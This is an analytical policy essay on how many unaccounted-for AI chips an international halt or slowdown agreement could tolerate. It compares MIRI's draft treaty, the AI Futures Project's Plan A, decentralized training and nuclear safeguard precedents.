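A research project that uses little compute can have large effects. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Barnett estimates that the experiments in their paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100e at usable speed could do the same arithmetic in about 11 hours. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2.

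For a run that would otherwise take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a cut of that size saves 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 155,000 times what the experiments used. Everyone who reads the paper can make the same saving on every later run. The experiments are negligible when counted in FLOP, but they helped later developers more than a large training run would have.

The transformer was not an exception. Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible on 8 H100s, and about half would have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

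Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. But the tests sometimes needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Those for ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

If research set the tolerance, the figure would be about 8 H100e, a single server. Barnett's data may understate or overstate the compute that research needs. He counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, so he missed failed attempts and many later tests of ideas on larger models. The speed of the hardware used for the median innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. But researchers with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They could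 also run the same chips for longer, so a limit on speed would exclude fewer innovations than the data suggest.

No inspectorate could account for every server in a large country, and lowering the tolerance to 8 H100e would not change that. MIRI's draft instead restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training them outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Barnett similarly finds from his data that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically, and suggests combining them with legal restrictions.

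Scher and colleagues think inspectors could watch researchers more easily than small groups of chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method found in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

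They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such restrictions may also become less effective. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions more have some technical knowledge, so a state could recruit a team that no inspector had heard of. If agents take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people. But it will need more chips to run the agents, and inspectors are more likely to notice 1,500 missing H100e than 8.

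### Two ways to choose

One option is to base the figure on the prohibited activity that needs the least compute. A violator could choose that activity, so any higher figure would leave at least one violation that inspectors could miss. The other option is to base the figure on the activity that the agreement was made to prevent, and accept that chip accounting won't detect some lesser violations.

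The next table applies both rules to three agreements. The first is a halt with the limits in MIRI's draft. The second is a hypothetical slowdown that lets developers keep training below a higher limit and sets the post-training limit at a tenth of that. The third, also hypothetical, doesn't restrict training and bans only one misuse, running AI agents to break into computer networks. Its parties mainly fear a campaign by 30,000 agents at once.

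| Agreement | Least compute | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: no training above 10^24 FLOP, no post-training above 10^23, no research into better algorithms | 8 H100e (research) | 116 H100e (training) |
| Slowdown: no training above 10^26 FLOP, no post-training above 10^25 | 1,160 H100e (post-training) | 11,600 H100e (training) |
| Ban on AI break-ins | 2 H100e (one copy of Qwen3-235B) | 1,500 H100e (30,000 agents) |

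For a halt, the least-compute rule produces a figure that is inconsistent with the rest of the agreement. A country could follow every declaration rule in MIRI's draft and still have thousands of times the significant quantity in small undeclared clusters. Inspectors would always have grounds for suspicion everywhere, which wouldn't help them decide where to look.

The rule would also distort negotiations. Each additional ban could lower the tolerance for the whole agreement, even if the parties had other ways to enforce that ban. A government that wanted to ban dangerous research might drop the idea to keep the permitted number of missing chips high enough for inspectors to verify.

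Choosing by purpose avoids this, but it lets governments pick a convenient purpose. The IAEA's member states kept a high figure for plutonium partly because a lower one would have cost more. Parties to a halt could similarly say that they were worried only about models larger than Grok 4, and accept a shortfall of more than 50,000 H100e. The rule also assumes that a cheat will take the route the negotiators expected. A state will not train a more capable model from scratch if it can get the same result by improving a downloaded one.

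The parties could avoid the worst of both problems by listing every activity that would defeat the agreement's purpose on its own and basing the figure on the one that needs the least compute. Small-scale research would usually be left off the list, because an algorithm does no harm until someone uses it to train or run a model, which also takes chips. The parties would still have to lower the figure when research reduced the compute that the listed activities need.

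Under a halt, both training and post-training would stay on the list, since either could produce a model more capable than any that existed when the agreement began. The figure would then be 12 H100e if the parties trusted MIRI's post-training limit, or about 116 if they thought a dangerous improvement would take about as much compute as DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1. Both numbers are so low that a halt would have to rely heavily on intelligence, whistleblowers and controls on research as well as on counting chips.

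A slowdown would leave more room for unaccounted compute. Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026, though President Trump rejected new rules. Developers would keep improving their models openly, so a covert project would have to overtake them to defeat the agreement's purpose. If it could do so only by training from scratch, the figure would be 11,600 H100e. If 10^25 FLOP of post-training could take an open model past the declared frontier, the figure would be 1,160 H100e. Hidden agents could also matter, but only if they sped up research enough to give the cheat a lead. An estimate of 1,500 H100e for that is at best a guess.

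For a ban on a specific misuse, the figure depends on whether the misuse requires many chips. A campaign of break-ins by tens of thousands of agents would occupy hundreds or thousands of H100e, and a chip count might reveal that they were missing. Someone who wanted help designing a biological weapon might need only one copy of an open model, which could run on two H100s. Counting chips cannot prevent that, and governments would do better to control other things the weapon requires, such as synthetic DNA.

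## A fixed amount or a share of the world's compute

Every figure so far is a fixed number of chips. If 11,600 H100e can complete a forbidden training run in 100 days, they can do it whether the rest of the world owns 20 million H100e or 2 billion. Some planners worry more that a covert project might overtake the developers who obey the rules. They care about the project's share of the world's compute, so a given number of missing chips matters less to them as everyone else acquires more. When chip production grows quickly, the two views soon lead to very different tolerances for missing compute.

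### Why the absolute number might count

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to track down chips sold before an agreement begins, even if new chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power. They argue that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". They believe that a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would threaten everybody no matter who built it or where, so they want inspectors to find every data centre that could train one. A hidden data centre large enough to do this would be just as dangerous however small its share of the world's computing power.

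The argument assumes that others could not use their greater computing power to contain the danger. Scher and colleagues expect some AI-assisted attacks, possibly including biological weapons, to be much easier than defending against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might be unstoppable for a time. If Scher and colleagues are wrong, and many people with better models could contain a worse model held in secret, the ratio would matter more than they allow.

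On the absolute view, who owns the chips also makes no difference. A reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from starting its own superintelligence project. A MIRI staff member compared the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction from such groups, and hoped that a crackdown on smuggling and a shortage of willing experts would prevent it. A planner worried only about a rival state taking the lead could ignore the cartel, because it has no prospect of overtaking the United States or China.

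### The case for the ratio

The fullest case for the relative view is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the AI 2027 scenario. It is a detailed story about how the American government could handle superintelligence well. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its central proposal as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

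Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s they allow more capable models, raising the limit for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause once models are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. According to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the deal is meant to let each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

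A covert project defeats that purpose if it gets ahead of the declared developers, and one of the plan's authors has explained why this is unlikely. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e, and developers use roughly half of them for AI research and development. The covert project has about 500,000, which is 0.25 per cent of the total and about 0.5 per cent of the compute used for research. Because compute is a key driver of progress, the project moves much more slowly than everybody else. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace, in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's authors.

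The 500,000 H100e is an assumption for one branch of the story, and the project might have several times as many. A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Out of 200 million H100e, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million before adjusting for the chance that the project is detected. Alexander uses 1.5 per cent, or 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the range.

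How far such a project would fall behind depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. The next table shows how many years the covert project would need to match one year of progress by the declared developers, if they use 100 million H100e for research and it uses all its compute.

| Hidden compute | If progress is proportional to compute | If 100 times the compute gives 10 times the progress | If 100 times the compute gives 4 times the progress |
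|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 200 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 67 years | 8 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 million H100e | 33 years | 6 years | 3 years |

These relationships are simple illustrations, and the authors' analysis is more detailed. Alexander reports that the authors expect a state with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly. The declared developers would have needed a year or two from the start of 2029, so the estimate of more than a decade is roughly in line with the middle column. If the last column were closer to the truth, the state would need only three to six years.

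### How likely someone is to find it

The plan relies on detection as well as on a covert project being slow. One author thinks someone would very likely detect a covert project with 500,000 H100e. By 2040, the author expects to be very confident that no such project exists, thanks to technology such as better lie detectors and ways to verify what chips are doing without revealing their owners' secrets. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

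The size of the project does help investigators. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 500,000 H100s would cost about $16 billion. Scher and Thiergart expect a covert project's purchases of chips and other data centre parts to leave a money trail. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal at one site, though they do not rule it out. A project of the assumed size would need five such sites or a larger number of smaller ones, and each additional site would need staff who could reveal the project.

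But a state could steal chips from companies that had bought them for ordinary purposes, and the financial records might look much like those of normal business. The better verification methods would also arrive late. If the United States needs lie detectors that nobody has built yet to be sure China has no hidden project, it cannot be sure in 2029, when the deal starts.

### The two rules over five years

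Suppose an agreement adopted the scenario's 0.25 per cent as a tolerance. The scenario does not propose this, but the example shows what happens to a relative limit over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have produced about 20 million H100e in total so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier forecast by the group behind the scenario, projects that the world's stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year for three years. At that rate, 20 million becomes 228 million after three years, close to the figure in Plan A. The last two rows extend the same growth for another two years.

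| Year | World stock (H100e) | 0.25 per cent of it | Largest run those chips could do in 100 days | A fixed 11,600 H100e as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 50,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.058% |
| 1 | 45 million | 113,000 | 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.026% |
| 2 | 101 million | 253,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.011% |
| 3 | 228 million | 570,000 | 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.005% |
| 4 | 513 million | 1.28 million | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.002% |
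| 5 | 1.15 billion | 2.88 million | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.001% |

The relative tolerance is about four times the fixed one at the start and about 250 times after five years. By then, a country could have enough unaccounted-for chips to do 50 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days and still be within the relative tolerance. To enforce the fixed tolerance, inspectors would have to account for all but one in every 100,000 chips.

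The two rules treat the chips already smuggled to China differently. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled there through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 3.3 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, or 13 times the relative tolerance. After three years of growth in the world stock, the same chips would make up 0.29 per cent, almost within the limit, even if none had been found.

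A tolerance that grows automatically also lets a cheating state divert more chips. Between the start and the third year, the tolerance would rise by about 520,000 H100e, and a state could divert that much new production without raising an alarm. Under Plan A, both governments watch the factories and follow new chips to their data centres, so the number of hidden chips should not grow. Growth in declared compute might justify worrying less about old missing chips, but it doesn't justify tolerating new losses. Even a planner who accepts the relative view could therefore set the tolerance as a percentage of the stock when the agreement begins and keep that number fixed.

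It is also unclear which compute should count in the comparison. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one of its companies to match American capabilities. If ten declared companies divided 100 million H100e equally and kept their results to themselves, each would have 10 million. The covert project with 500,000 would then have a twentieth as much compute as each company, rather than a two-hundredth of the combined total. Plan A avoids some of this difficulty by making developers publish their research, so each company can build on the others' experiments.

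### Whether progress needs that much compute

The relative argument depends on its assumption about how compute affects progress. If most improvements in AI come from ideas that researchers can test with little compute, developers with 100 million H100e will progress far less than 200 times as fast as a rival with 500,000. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which supports this possibility.

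A commenter on the plan argued the opposite, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The claim and the catalogue may be compatible, because the claim is about the size of the gains and the catalogue counts inventions. Researchers might think of a method on a single server and still need thousands of chips to learn whether it improves large models. AI companies' use of compute also suggests that experiments matter, since OpenAI and two Chinese companies used several times as much compute on other research and development as on final training runs. This evidence doesn't settle which column of the table is right. Companies with a lot of money might run many experiments of little value that a poorer project would skip.

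A critic of the supplement raised an objection that does not depend on the ratio. By one estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the usable speed of one H100e. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain existed, 500,000 H100e could run about half a million human-level minds, however many chips the rest of the world had. Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has such an algorithm. But if someone discovered one, the hidden chips could be dangerous even if the declared developers had many more.

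### Ideas leak more easily than chips

A covert project does not have to make every discovery itself. Plan A requires companies to make their research public, partly so that outsiders can judge whether it is safe, and accepts that covert projects would read the same papers. In one episode of *AI 2040*, companies investigate an AI design that could keep learning on the job from relatively little data. The transparency rules make this work public, and one concern in the debate that follows is that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

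For this reason, the paper favors getting most progress from adding chips. Suppose the declared developers have 200 times as much compute as the covert project and want to become eight times as productive. If they do this by adding chips, their advantage grows to 1,600 to 1. If they instead publish an algorithm that makes every chip eight times as productive, the covert project can use it too, and the advantage stays at 200 to 1. The algorithm also lets the hidden chips do eight times as much as before, which is what matters on the absolute view.

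The paper distinguishes ideas by how much they would help a small secret project. A new model design or training method is easy to copy from a description. A large library of training tasks, or software designed closely around particular chips, is harder to transfer, and some methods work only at large scale. Regulators could steer companies towards the discoveries that would help such a project least. They would have to do so before the discoveries are made, since nobody can withdraw a published idea.

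One commenter on the project's announcement proposed restricting publication instead. American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories, and only researchers with security clearance could see advanced work. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn about any very efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. Secrecy might still keep the algorithm from criminals and smaller states, but it would do little about the covert projects that Plan A is mainly designed to outpace, because the governments best able to hide chips would also be supervising the research.

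Another suggestion in the same discussion, called Plan A*, was to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more slowly. The commenter who proposed it guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. A tolerance set as a share of the world's compute would then allow fewer hidden chips. If the world's stock stayed at 20 million H100e, 500,000 hidden ones would be 2.5 per cent of it, ten times their share in Plan A. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A builds up a huge stock of compute that companies could turn to dangerous research at once if the deal collapsed. Slower growth in the stock would reduce that danger too.

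### When the declared developers stop

The relative view depends on other developers advancing faster than the covert project. If they agree to pause, their lead stops growing, and a covert project that would never have overtaken them without the pause can catch up.

A large enough lead can protect a short pause. Suppose the declared developers stop with a lead that took them two years to build. In the middle column of the table above, a project with 500,000 H100e would need 28 years to catch up, and one with 3 million would need about 12. In the last column, the times are about ten and six years. Plan A's pause lasts about five years, from the mid-2030s to 2040, so even the fastest of these projects would not quite catch up. Theft of the leading models would remove the lead immediately, which is one reason the plan keeps those models in heavily guarded data centres.

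MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and developers' current leads would not protect it for that long. A percentage tolerance would also be far too loose. If the world's stock stayed at 20 million H100e, 0.25 per cent would be 50,000 H100e, enough to complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. Destroying declared chips would make the percentage even less useful. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's work, 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give a significant one in 2040 if the world had dismantled its chip supply chain instead.

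### MIRI's answer to cheating

MIRI has replied to the objection that states would sign a halt and then cheat. The reply divides the problem into detecting a violation and making states unwilling to attempt one. Its author is optimistic that investigators could find the vast majority of existing chips and, once the factories were monitored, effectively all new ones. The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows.

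Those numbers are very large compared with MIRI's own limits. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 28 hours on 10,000 H100e and 33 minutes on 500,000. In a year, 500,000 H100e could do about 30 runs of Grok 4's size. If the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, chip accounting alone would fail to enforce the halt from the first day, even if the low end of the guess is right.

MIRI expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out and investigators find more of them, but says it knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. If a tenth failed every year and nobody replaced them, 500,000 would become about 174,000 after ten years. That is still 1,500 times the 116 H100e that could complete the forbidden run in 100 days.

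The rest of the defence therefore depends on stopping research. The author's gut estimate is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier algorithms, progress would slow to about a third of its present speed. Inspectors could concentrate on those people. But the author estimates from Barnett's data that MIRI's chip controls would prevent only about a third of innovations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that research has stopped, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

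MIRI recognises that this becomes harder if AI systems can do the research. At the 20 agents per H100e assumed earlier, 500,000 H100e could run 10 million agents. Much of the covert project's workforce would then be in the same hidden buildings as its chips, and interviews with 500 well-known researchers would reveal little about it.

MIRI's final safeguard is enforcement. It believes that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would insist on invasive inspections and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused. That threat might deter a government from openly refusing inspections, but it is less useful against a suspected secret project, because up to 500,000 H100e could be missing even if nobody was cheating. A shortfall of that size could not justify an attack by itself, so the coalition would need other evidence, such as a defector or intercepted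 messages. A government that started a secret project would presumably also be less afraid of superintelligence than MIRI assumes, or more confident that it could control one.

Some critics also worry that a halt would leave governments ignorant of what a covert project could achieve. MIRI considers letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheat might have. This could replace guesses about the first table with observations. But the authorities would have to create the capabilities that the agreement is meant to prevent, and MIRI is undecided about whether the knowledge would be worth the risk.

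### Using the lower figure

An agreement that lets declared developers continue could use both rules, since a covert project might defeat it either by taking the lead or by reaching a dangerous capability while still behind. The parties would calculate both figures and use the lower one. If they feared any secret run of 10^28 FLOP within a year, whatever other developers had achieved, the fixed amount would be the roughly 317,000 H100e needed for such a run. At the growth rates above, 0.25 per cent of the world's stock would be the lower figure for a little over two years, and the fixed amount would be lower after that.

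Under a halt, the frontier doesn't move, so only the fixed amount matters. Only the fixed amount matters, too, if the parties think that one dangerous model would be a catastrophe even if everyone else had better ones. A government that accepts a limit set as a share of the world's compute is betting that declared developers will keep advancing and that their lead will protect it. Before tolerating half a million unaccounted-for H100e on that basis, it would want much better evidence about how slowly a project of that size would progress.

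## A country's total or each site

Whether the parties choose a fixed number of chips or a share of the world's stock, they must decide if the limit applies to a country's total or to each site. An aggregate limit caps the total unaccounted compute in a country. A per-site limit sets the size below which an owner need not declare a single cluster or location. A per-site limit is easier to write into law, because every site has an owner who can obey it. But it does not cap the total across sites, and a covert project could draw on chips from many of them.

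### What a per-site limit leaves open

Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100e, the owner of a site with 15 does not have to declare it. Ten thousand such sites would hold 150,000 H100e without any owner breaking the rules. In 100 days these chips could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about two and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4. The significant quantity for a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time is 11,600 H100e, so the exempt sites would hold about 13 significant quantities. Lowering the limit to 8 H100e would roughly halve the total, but more sites could make up the difference.

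The higher the limit, the fewer sites it takes to get around it. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their draft in which countries would declare data centres above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Until the limit was lowered further, two undeclared sites of 6,000 H100e each would be enough for the run of 10^26 FLOP.

Under the draft, owners may keep small sets of chips undeclared only if they do not link them into larger clusters, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for forbidden training. Governments may not split up large clusters to avoid declaring them, and they must make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than 1 H100e. Scher and colleagues considered registering all such chips and sales. They left this out partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once countries have catalogued the larger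 clusters. They may be right, but the draft does not specify how many loose chips would be too many, so nobody could tell if they were wrong.

The draft's nearest rule to a national total is that a country may not keep its AI chips in more places than inspectors can monitor. The agreement's technical body could order the country to move its chips into fewer places. If the parties applied this rule to small sites, it would roughly limit the total without setting a number.

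### What a total leaves open

An aggregate limit has the opposite weakness, because no single owner is responsible for meeting it. Suppose an agreement tolerated 5,800 unaccounted H100e in a country, half the significant quantity, and had no rule for individual sites. If 3,000 hospitals, laboratories and small firms each bought two H100s, the country would exceed the limit. No buyer would have acted suspiciously or could have known that its purchase mattered. The government would have no obvious basis for choosing whose chips to take away, and inspectors would not know where to look for a violation, if there was one.

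Inspectors also cannot count undeclared chips directly. They have to estimate the number by taking the chips that a country has made or imported and subtracting those it has exported, declared or destroyed. A mistake in any of these figures carries over into the estimate. MIRI's draft would remove one source of mistakes by treating broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

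Adding up chips by owner would make somebody responsible for at least part of the total. A company with 500 sites of 15 H100e each would have to declare all 7,500, although no single site exceeded the limit. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz favour something similar in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many locations, so governments can keep track of what those companies buy. Cloud providers also know which customers rent a lot of compute.

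This works best for large runs by private companies. It works less well for smaller runs, because far more than a dozen organisations could afford 11,600 H100e, and even more could afford 116. It also works less well when the suspected violator is a government, since the government supplies the ownership records.

### Whether scattered chips count as one quantity

A limit on a country's total compute makes sense only if chips in different buildings can do the same forbidden work together. They can run AI agents this way, because the copies of a model hardly need to communicate. Training is harder to divide. Normally, each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change, and the chips then average their results before starting the next step. Fast cables make this practical in a data centre. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over a typical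 home internet connection would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Low-communication training avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data before the sites exchange their changes, average them and continue from the result. Researchers published the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. They found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut the traffic by a factor of 500. In the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, the sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

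The method wastes some compute because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is worse than a single model trained on all the data. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about 6, which it calls a naive estimate. The next table applies the same rate, a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, to sites of 15 H100e.

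| Sites | Total H100e | Compute needed, compared with one site | H100e in one place that could do the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 1.5 times | 80 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 2.5 times | 610 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 3.8 times | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 6 times | 25,000 |

Even after this loss, the 10,000 exempt sites would be equivalent to more than two significant quantities. One thousand sites would hold more than 11,600 H100e but would provide the effective compute of only a third of that number.

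Developers have demonstrated the method only on much smaller runs. As of the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The loss in performance at that scale seems modest. INTELLECT-1's test results were similar to those of an ordinary model trained with about as much compute at around the same time. Developers have also spread post-training, which requires less communication, across separate machines. One project used more than 800 of them to post-train a model with 32 billion weights.

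According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the largest published training run of the DiLoCo type in 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 73 billion weights. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of MIRI's limit of 10^24. Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2, which is of similar size but was trained on much more text. For an agreement with a limit as low as MIRI's, there is therefore little doubt that chips at different sites count as one total. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger than any published run of this type, so at that scale the case for adding up the chips relies partly on forecasts.

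Opinions on those forecasts have changed quickly. When the largest such model had 10 billion weights, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. By December 2025, Epoch AI considered such training technically feasible. It found that the compute used in these projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in five and a half years.

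Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. To estimate how large the projects could become, it looked at two other networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached a speed that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and complete runs 50 to 5,000 times as large as their biggest so far.

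The upper half of that range extends well past 10^26 FLOP. The lower end reflects how hard it is to recruit volunteers and raise money, which would matter less to a government that already had the chips. An inspectorate should therefore assume that scattered chips can work together on a run of 10^26 FLOP, even though nobody has demonstrated this.

### How MIRI changed its definition

Low-communication training led MIRI to revise its definition of a covered chip cluster, the set of chips that an owner must declare. The first version covered any set with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one set if they were in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceeded 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked on the same task over a network. Three servers in the same building with eight H100s each would form a covered cluster.

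MIRI set its threshold at 25 gigabits per second because almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast, while developers normally train on much faster ones. An ordinary owner would therefore not cross the threshold by accident, and slower connections seemed useless for training large models. Rahman has modeled training over connections of 100 megabits per second, 250 times slower than the threshold, so that last assumption no longer holds.

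The first definition already forbade such training, since the chips would be working on the same task. MIRI recognised that this would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one small site would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection to other sites. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which an inspector can check at each site without knowing about the others.

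Memory matters because each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman calculates that the new limit reduces the largest model an undeclared site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer could train a smaller model on far more data, but with diminishing returns, or divide each copy of a larger model among several sites, which would then have to communicate much more.

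According to MIRI's announcement, the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also gives a factor of five for a model of equal quality, but estimates that the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run rises by only roughly 50 per cent. Neither cost increase would deter a government with a large budget. The extra sites are more useful, because each needs equipment and staff, and any one site could lead investigators to the rest. The change places little burden on honest owners, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory.

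These results come from a simulation by Rahman, who works at MIRI. He assumed a developer with ample funds that wanted a model like Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. No site could exceed 16 H100e, messages took a tenth of a second to arrive, and the authorities were actively searching for the project. The developer had up to 740 days. Rahman derived this period from the same kind of formula that Epoch AI uses for the longest worthwhile training run, assuming that under MIRI's agreement hardware would improve by 6 per cent a year, algorithms by 50 per cent and budgets by 3 per cent:

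1 ÷ ln(1.06 × 1.5 × 1.03) ≈ 2.03 years

Some assumptions favour a developer that cheats. The simulated developer never runs out of good training data, is willing to risk discovery for two years and has no sites that fail or report late. Rahman thinks relaxing these assumptions would reduce the model's quality or cause delays, but would not make the training infeasible.

A more serious objection is that the simulation extrapolates far beyond what has been tested. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, each with at most 16 billion weights, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He describes most of his extrapolations as pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them predicted. But he warns that the results are especially uncertain when each copy of a model is divided among sites. Under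 cautious assumptions, a network of 2,000 sites would achieve only about half as much as in his best guess.

Dividing copies among sites is one of the two ways a cheat can still respond to the memory limit, so the factor of five and both cost estimates depend partly on the least tested part of the model. These figures are good enough to justify an easy change to the definition, but not to calculate how many small sites an agreement can tolerate. The new definition still sets no maximum number of sites. Ten thousand sites, each with 15 H100s and 1,200 GB of memory, would remain exempt.

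### What nuclear agreements add up

Nuclear safeguards have dealt with small holdings since the 1970s. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state ask the agency to exempt some of its material. Paragraph 37 limits the total exempt in the whole state at any one time. The limit is 1 kg for plutonium and highly enriched uranium together, counting only the uranium-235 in the uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

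None of these limits exceeds a significant quantity. One kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium and a twenty-fifth of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so a state cannot assemble a significant quantity of either from exemptions alone. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is exactly one significant quantity, but natural uranium takes much longer to turn into bomb parts. A rule for chips modelled on the stricter, one-kilogram limit would keep the total in exempt sites well below 11,600 H100e.

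Paragraph 37 is only a partial precedent for combining the two kinds of limit, because it does not restrict how much exempt material a state may keep in one place. Its exemptions are also less automatic than MIRI's. A state has to request them, so the agency knows which material is exempt, whereas MIRI's exemption would cover a small cluster of chips even if no one had recorded that it exists. NRC's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, which sets out the American rules, lists the kinds of material that qualify, such as a few grams in a measuring instrument, and requires that the operator learn of each exemption promptly.

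The IAEA's later Additional Protocol combines a limit for each location with a total. One version, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states, requires details of every location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough to make fuel. States need not list locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes individually, but they must report the combined holdings of these locations if the total exceeds 10 tonnes. Six locations with 3 tonnes each would therefore be reported as a total of 18 tonnes. Thirty locations with 0.9 tonnes each would hold 27 tonnes, but the rule would not require states to report them.

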